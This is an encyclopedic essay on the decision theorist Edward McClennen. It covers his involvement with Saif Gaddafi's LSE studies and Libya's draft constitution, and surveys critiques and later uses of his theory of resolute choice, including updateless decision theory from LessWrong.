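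McClennen encouraged him, writing in July 2002 that as course director he could tailor Saif's first year and let him put off some of the formal philosophy courses. He added that reasonable results would probably lead to a doctoral place, and he helped Saif with the application form. Saif had a degree in architecture and an executive MBA, and Woolf heard that these were enough for admission. "If you erase his name... he would be in," said Luc Bovens, who later headed the department.

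Saif struggled at first. McClennen asked a doctoral student, Philipp Dorstewitz, to help Saif, and Dorstewitz tutored him about four times a week, once on a private jet the day before an examination. Saif finished in 2003 with 66 and 65 in his philosophy courses, 51 and 54 in his other courses, and a distinction for his thesis. Mary Kaldor, who had taught him, suspected that he had received a lot of help with the thesis. McClennen told colleagues that another professor had assured him it was Saif's own work. Woolf thought this was an unusual thing to say about a student hoping to start a doctorate.

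In September 2003 McClennen recommended Saif to the Department of Government. He wrote that everyone had agreed that admitting Saif to the master's programme was "a very risky gamble", but "the gamble has paid off, and has done so very handsomely!" He also asked the department to consider that Saif had played a key role in changing Libya's policy and was likely to become the country's next leader. He thought LSE would make a great mistake if it missed the chance to contribute to Saif's education.

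The department decided that Saif was not ready. McClennen, who was returning to the United States, then offered to arrange a year of preparatory courses for him. Rodney Barker, who handled the department's doctoral admissions, replied that any such course would have to be open to all applicants. McClennen was asking Barker to look past the admission rules to the good that one exception might do, though he had said that people should treat the rules of a practice as Barker was treating these.

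In McClennen's defence, the philosophers at LSE did count an applicant's promise of doing good in the world in the applicant's favour. Woolf called this the "idealism factor", and it helped Saif gain admission to the Department of Philosophy as a research student that November. But even Nancy Cartwright, who became his main supervisor, thought that McClennen had "badly misadvised" him. She wrote that McClennen had tried to organise an interdisciplinary programme for Saif and had never accepted that every LSE doctorate had to be based in one department.

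McClennen kept commenting on parts of the thesis at Cartwright's request, without pay. He also dealt with Saif's assistant, Omran Bukhres, who used recorded conversations with Saif to revise drafts. In January 2006 Bukhres asked McClennen to explain a supervisor's comments, because his own understanding of the subject was "very limited". The following year, McClennen and a consultant edited a slide presentation for Saif's oral examination, but the examiners did not let Saif use one. Cartwright did not know the full extent of the help Saif was getting.

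Woolf declined to judge whether any of this help was improper, and left the authenticity of Saif's work to a University of London panel. Woolf mainly criticized LSE's management. Times Higher Education's *Woolf returns damning verdict on LSE’s Libya links* (2011) reported that Saif seemed likely to keep his doctorate.

### A constitution for Libya

On 19 November 2004, McClennen accepted an invitation to join an international committee exploring a more democratic constitution for Libya. He made 15 trips there for this work, some while Saif was still a student. Woolf thought that LSE would probably not have allowed one of its own professors to do this while teaching Saif, though it had no written rule on the matter. McClennen answered that he no longer represented the school. He had left its staff, had no official role in the doctorate and was never listed as a supervisor. Woolf replied that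 an outsider could still have taken him for a representative of LSE, and recommended that the school's new ethics code cover people in his position.

Syracuse University mentions a grant to draft a Bill of Rights and several trips a year from 2004 to 2008, while Piper and the obituary date the work to 2005 to 2007. The shorter period may cover only the drafting.

According to Piper, McClennen drafted the Bill of Rights himself and wrote the constitution's Preamble. Piper doesn't mention the rejected applications or the doubts about outside help. The Preamble promises equality before the law, health care, housing and education, and condemns violence as a way of imposing ideas. Piper quotes it in full as an expression of McClennen's own values, which it probably is in part, but he was writing for Gaddafi's Libya. It uses the word "Jamahiriya", Gaddafi's term for a state of the masses, and its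 hope that everyone can become "a partner rather than a wage earner" echoes a slogan from Gaddafi's *Green Book*.

When the uprising began in February 2011, McClennen sent the Preamble to Saif and begged him to break with his father and brothers and "take up the cause of freedom and justice". Saif did not reply and stayed with the regime, so the gamble that McClennen had declared won in 2003 failed. Woolf acknowledged that people might have praised LSE if Saif had turned out to be a reformer. Barker's objection would still have stood, because it was about fairness to other applicants.

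### Syracuse and *Rational Society*

McClennen taught at Syracuse from 2003 and kept publishing there despite serious health problems. Ben Bradley, who chaired the philosophy department, remembered him as rigorous, insightful and very supportive of his students.

In *Rational cooperation* (2012), McClennen again argued against Harsanyi, who with the mathematician John Nash had developed the usual theory of how rational people divide the gains from an agreement. Nash's rule picks the arrangement with the largest product of the two sides' gains, each measured against having no agreement. McClennen objected that this bases a theory of cooperation on the outlook of people who do not cooperate, and he doubted that such people could secure all the benefits of cooperation. He proposed a theory of "Full Cooperation", which first discards any arrangement that could be improved for one person without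 making another worse off, and then picks the most equal of the rest.

Suppose two people can gain 5 each, 12 and 4, or 3 each. Nash's rule picks 12 and 4 because the product of those gains, 12 × 4 = 48, is larger than 5 × 5 = 25 or 3 × 3 = 9. McClennen's rule discards 3 each, since both people can do better, and picks 5 each.

McClennen regarded his result as essentially a version of Rawls's theory of justice, but he reached it without asking what people would choose if they did not know their place in society. His argument therefore did not depend on the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi over how to choose under that kind of ignorance, which he had written about in 1981. He also thought his result gave a new basis for the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's principle that people who restrict their freedom for a joint enterprise may expect the same from others who benefit.

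But McClennen's theory, unlike Nash's, has to compare one person's gains with another's. Utility has no natural unit, so tripling the second person's numbers would not change that person's preferences. The first two options would then become (5, 15) and (12, 12). Nash's rule would still pick the second, but the second would now also be the most equal. McClennen needs a way to decide which scale is right, or something other than utility to measure, as Rawls had in primary goods.

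He was also writing a book, *Rational Society: Foundations for a Theory of Rights and Justice*. Piper describes it as a return to the project of basing a just society on rational choice, without assuming any moral values, after Rawls, Gauthier and others had run into difficulties with it. McClennen wanted to work out what resolute choice implies for game theory and build a theory of justice on cooperation, the aim he had pursued since his 1968 dissertation. He retired in 2013 and died that November, leaving the manuscript unfinished.

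## Critics and later users of resolute choice, 1988 to 2026

The theory of justice that McClennen left unfinished in 2013 depends on the claim that a person can have reason to carry out a plan he would not choose afresh. Other decision theorists had by then disputed this claim for 25 years. Some critics objected to the preferences that make resolution necessary. Others doubted that people can be resolute, or that they should be.

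### Independence or ordering

In 1988 *Economics and Philosophy* published an article by the philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld, with comments by McClennen and Hammond. According to the *Editors' Note*, Hammond opposed any weakening of expected utility theory, while McClennen would give up independence. Seidenfeld would keep independence and give up the part of ordering that requires a person to rank every pair of options.

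Seidenfeld argued that people who violate independence make incoherent decisions over time, even if they are sophisticated. For example, a man might prefer $2,400 for sure to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. He might also find $2,300 for sure exactly as good as the 33/34 chance of $2,500. He is offered either a 34% chance of $2,350 or entry to a draw that he has a 34% chance of winning. If he wins the draw, he chooses between $2,300 and the 33/34 chance of $2,500. His best plan is to enter and take the gamble, which gives him a 33% chance of $2,500 overall, and his worst is to enter and take the $2,300. Yet if he wins, he will be indifferent between the gamble and the $2,300.

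Seidenfeld's principle of dynamic substitution forbids this pattern. It requires that an acceptable plan stay acceptable when one of its later choices is replaced by another that the agent finds equally good. Seidenfeld preferred Isaac Levi's theory, which keeps independence but lets an agent leave some options unranked, and argued that it avoids this incoherence.

McClennen replied that the principle begs the question against anyone who doubts independence. Wlodek Rabinowicz (1995) similarly argues that the two principles may be so closely related that they are equally doubtful. Both assume that a person can value one part of a gamble without looking at the rest, which the man in the example does not do. Seidenfeld then offered a separate proof of dynamic substitution, which Rabinowicz called invalid. Seidenfeld answered that the proof covers only agents whose preferences stay stable, so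 Rabinowicz examined what "stable" means in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents* (2000). McClennen seems to have the stronger case. A resolute chooser has no difficulty with the example, because he has planned to take the gamble and does not treat the $2,300 as an equally good way to finish.

### Starting afresh at each choice

Hammond's more fundamental objection is that if the value of an act lies in its consequences, a person who reaches a later choice point should look only at what can still happen. They cannot change a draw they have already survived or take an offer they have already refused, so treating the choice as a new problem just means attending to what they can affect.

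The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends the same idea in an online discussion of people who leave options unranked. Suppose someone cannot rank trips to Rome and Paris, even when Rome comes with $10. He has Rome and the $10, swaps them for Paris, and later swaps Paris for Rome without the money. Neither swap goes against his preferences, but he has lost $10. Seidenfeld's solution therefore has its own problems over time. One remedy is a rule against taking anything worse than an option already turned down. Gustafsson classes this as a form of resolute choice and rejects it. He argues that when the person holds Paris, he can no longer get Rome with $10, and the fact that he once could "should not concern you".

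Gustafsson acknowledges that his argument needs a separate defence of separability. The loss of $10 does not provide one, since a person who followed the rule would not lose the money. McClennen made a similar point about the argument for independence, which also reaches its conclusion only by assuming that the agent will ignore how he reached his current position. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson argues that different versions of independence need different assumptions to support them.

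### Gauthier and the toxin puzzle

David Gauthier was more sympathetic to McClennen, and his 1997 paper on resolute choice was both a critique and a defence. The two agreed that keeping a commitment can be rational, but only McClennen's agent prefers, when the time comes, to do what he planned. In a passage quoted in Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (2022), Gauthier allows that a person who keeps a commitment may expect his life to go less well from then on than if he did something else. Gauthier holds that he should keep it anyway, because his life can go better if he is able to make such commitments, and that he should "restrict [his] subsequent deliberation" accordingly.

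This means Gauthier does not have to explain where the new preference comes from, as McClennen does. But he must justify an act that the agent expects to make the rest of his own life worse. Mintoff calls this type of view a commitment account, on which an intention, together with a belief about how to carry it out, is a complete reason to act and needs no support from desire.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a puzzle that tests this view. A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You do not have to drink it to keep the money. By the afternoon the million is either in your account or not, so you have no reason to drink. But if you foresee this at midnight, it is hard to see how you can form the intention.

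Gauthier argues that drinking the toxin is rational because it was rational to intend to drink it. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects this inference, along with the suggestion that the intention binds like a promise to oneself. The million is a reason to have the intention at midnight, but it does not follow that anyone has a reason to drink in the afternoon. Gauthier can reply that people who accept Levy's reasoning will not get the million. That is a strong reason to want to be a different sort of person, but Levy can grant it and still hold that drinking is a mistake.

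### Compromise between selves

A person might accept all of Gauthier's reasoning and still fail to keep commitments. In *Shall We Be Resolute?*, Uzan-Milofsky (2009) asks whether people can change the way they deliberate to gain from cooperation, as both Gauthier and McClennen believe. Jaffray raises the same doubt about a single person's plans. If the agent picks the best plan at the start and never revises it, his later selves must abide by decisions they may no longer consider best. Jaffray calls this the dictatorship of the initial self. Choosing a plan this way can also be impractical, because a large decision tree may contain too many plans to compare.

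Jaffray therefore looks for the least cooperation among the agent's selves that will keep him from following a dominated plan. He begins with a rule that no self may make a choice that belongs only to dominated plans. The rule stops the agent from paying to return to an earlier position or to avoid information. But it does not always prevent a dominated plan, because choices that each belong to some undominated plan can combine into a dominated one.

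Jaffray's urn shows another limit of the rule. The rule forbids the ticket, which gives a 1/3 chance of $100 plus a sure dollar, because waiting for the coin and then betting on black or yellow always pays more. But once the coin has landed, the rule still allows the agent to bet on red, which he then prefers because he knows the odds. He ends up with a 1/3 chance of $100 and no extra dollar. His plan is not dominated, but at the start he would have preferred the ticket.

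Jaffray's stronger procedure begins with a list of plans, each of which maximises expected gain under some assignment of probabilities. It then works backward from the end of the decision tree, with each later self provisionally choosing how to continue. The earlier self can adopt a plan that keeps one of these choices, while other later selves change theirs to fit. The procedure never selects a dominated plan, and the first self does not dictate everything. But some later self may still have to act against its preferences, so the procedure requires less resolve but still requires some.

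### Does an old plan give a reason?

The philosopher Brian Hedden holds that what a person should rationally do depends only on the person's state of mind at that moment, so past selves have no claim on the present one. This view is known as time-slice rationality. A plan someone made last night may still be useful evidence, especially if he was alert then and is tired now. But if he sees clearly that another act would be better, the plan gives him no reason to reject that act.

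Hedden's view also removes one argument against McClennen. If rationality concerns single moments, a series of rational choices can end in a needless loss, just as two rational players can both do badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone who agrees with Hedden therefore cannot criticise people for violating independence merely because their choices over time lose them money. McClennen could also point out that an intention a person still has is part of his present state of mind. Hedden's focus on the present does not by itself show that such an intention is irrelevant.

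A person may remember his plan, have learned nothing unexpected, and yet prefer to deviate when the time comes to act. One example is the gambler who trusted himself to risk the $2,400 instead of paying an outsider $1 to choose for him. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen argued in his 1997 paper that such a plan can make sense both when the agent adopts it and when he acts, because coordination saves resources that he values at both times. The gambler did save a dollar, but after a good draw he keeps it whether or not he follows the plan, so following it gains him nothing more.

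So the gambler's reason to keep the plan must come from something other than the consequences of this one act. McClennen can say that the gambler has the dollar only because he is someone who keeps such plans, and that people who choose this way do better by both their earlier and later preferences. A defender of separability will agree that the gambler benefits from being such a person but deny that this matters once the draw is over. They disagree about whether rationality applies to single acts or to ways of choosing, which the payoffs alone cannot settle.

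McClennen's answer is much weaker when the later self gains nothing from the arrangement, as when there is no outsider and the gambler now wishes he had taken the side bet. His only reason to accept the plan is then that his earlier self wanted it, which makes Hedden's objection hard to answer.

### Piper, Buchak and Greene

Adrian Piper accepts the idea of resolute choice but gives it a Kantian basis. Kant held that reason requires people to act consistently with general principles, whatever they want. In *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, Piper discusses a person with circular preferences, who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. She says he should act only on his genuine preferences, which form a consistent ranking, and she takes this to be what acting resolutely means. She distinguishes this consistency from maximising utility. She also argues that McClennen's notions of commitment and coordination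 presuppose simpler capacities, such as evaluation and memory, since an agent has to connect his present choice with an earlier one before he can keep a plan.

Piper's account gives a firmer answer to why the plan matters, because abandoning it without a new reason would be inconsistent, however much the agent gained. But it also changes McClennen's theory by making a consistent ranking part of what resolution is, whereas McClennen denied that ordering had been shown to be a requirement of rationality.

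Lara Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, stays closer to McClennen's original purpose of defending people who do not maximise expected utility. Her theory allows people to give extra weight to worse outcomes. Her example is Rhoda, who starts with the worst result and adds each possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. Rhoda values an even chance of 100 or nothing at 0 + (½)² × 100 = 25, although its expected utility is 50.

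Now suppose that a coin gives Rhoda 100 on heads, and on tails lets her choose between a sure 30 and a second toss for 100 or nothing. After tails she will want the 30, since the second toss is worth only 25 to her. In advance, however, she prefers the plan of tossing again:

- Tossing again gives her a 75% chance of 100, worth 0.75² × 100 = 56.25.
- Taking the 30 gives her at least 30 and an even chance of 70 more, worth 30 + 0.5² × 70 = 47.5.

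A resolute Rhoda tosses again after tails. A sophisticated Rhoda knows that she would take the 30 instead, so she has to settle for the plan worth 47.5. Buchak had argued that either approach shows Rhoda to be rational over time. R. A. Briggs objected that sophisticated choice cannot show this. Buchak rejects the objection, but if Briggs is right, defending Rhoda requires resolute choice and an answer to the critics of separability.

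Briggs also objects that Rhoda loses a useful way of simplifying decisions. Someone who maximises expected utility can work out the value of the second toss once and use it in any larger gamble. Rhoda cannot, because the toss is worth less than 30 to her on its own and more than 30 as part of the plan. Buchak thinks Rhoda can still simplify her decisions in natural ways, but concedes that Briggs and another critic, Richard Pettigrew, have identified real drawbacks of the theory.

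Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, focuses on how McClennen argued. He groups McClennen with Gauthier, Christopher Meacham and Michael Bratman, who all tie rationality closely to how well people do. He quotes McClennen's description of the 1990 book as an argument for rationality as "a positive capacity, not a liability". Greene thinks none of the four had properly worked out the general justification for judging theories by their success.

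Greene tries to supply one, using a version of Newcomb's problem. A psychologist who predicts people well offers you $1,000. Last Friday he put $1 million in your account if he predicted that you would refuse the offer, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept. Accepting cannot change what is in the account, so it always leaves you $1,000 richer than refusing would. Yet people who refuse tend to be millionaires. Greene compares the problem to a drug trial, in which the researcher must first decide what to vary. If the researcher compares acts, accepting does better by $1,000. If the researcher compares decision theories, the theory on which people should refuse does much better, even when the psychologist tells them in advance what is in the account.

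Greene's comparison explains why both sides can cite better results. But it does not show that theories are the right thing to compare when a person has to choose an act, and Hammond and Levy would press this objection.

### Updateless decision theory

Writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, developed a similar idea. In 2009 Wei Dai drew on discussions there to propose updateless decision theory, under which an agent should act on the policy that was best before he learned his present situation.

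Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it pays him $10,000, but only if it predicted that he would pay on tails. In advance, the policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. The coin lands tails. The agent can now keep his $100, and paying will not bring him anything in return.

If a resolute agent knew about the offer before the toss and planned to pay, he pays. If he first hears of it after the coin has landed, he has no plan to carry out, so resolute choice gives him no reason to hand over the money. An updateless agent pays anyway, because he would have planned to pay. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* raises this kind of worry about McClennen in a footnote, which says that people cannot form plans for situations they did not anticipate.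 The post's author admits to not having read the relevant academic papers in full, but the point holds for resolute choice as McClennen described it.

The post also suggests that a person can close the gap by committing now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. A resolute agent who had adopted this very general plan before the predictor studied him would pay, even if he had never thought about coins. He would then act much like an updateless agent, though his reason would still be a plan he had actually made.

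The theories also differ in how they rank policies. Under Dai's theory, agents maximise expected utility, whereas McClennen wanted to leave room for people who do not. Rhoda measures utility in money, so she would plan to pay, a policy worth −100 + (½)² × 10,100 = 2,425 to her. Because paying might cost $100 and refusing costs nothing, someone who looks only at the worst result would plan to refuse, and he could carry out that plan resolutely.

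The post proposes treating commitment as separate from decision theory, so that people can see the value of binding their future selves without calling the later act rational. Dai objects in the comments, wanting to rule out a better account, on which people simply do what is rational at all times, before conceding that they should make their future selves irrational. McClennen took the same side against orthodox theory, since he held that the resolute act is itself rational.

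In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto accepts that being updateless is the right approach for someone who only wants to maximise expected value by his initial beliefs. But Soto thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they can get stuck with bad initial beliefs and fail to coordinate with one another. A resolute agent is less likely to get stuck with bad beliefs, because he can use everything he has learned up to the time he makes his plan.

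Some people try to reconcile the two approaches by saying that updateless theories evaluate policies and ordinary theories evaluate acts, much as Greene distinguishes two kinds of trial. *Coherent Care*, another LessWrong post, rejects this reconciliation. Someone might resist it because, in the coin case, the agent must either pay the $100 or keep it after tails, and knowing that one answer is right for policies and the other for acts does not tell him which to do.
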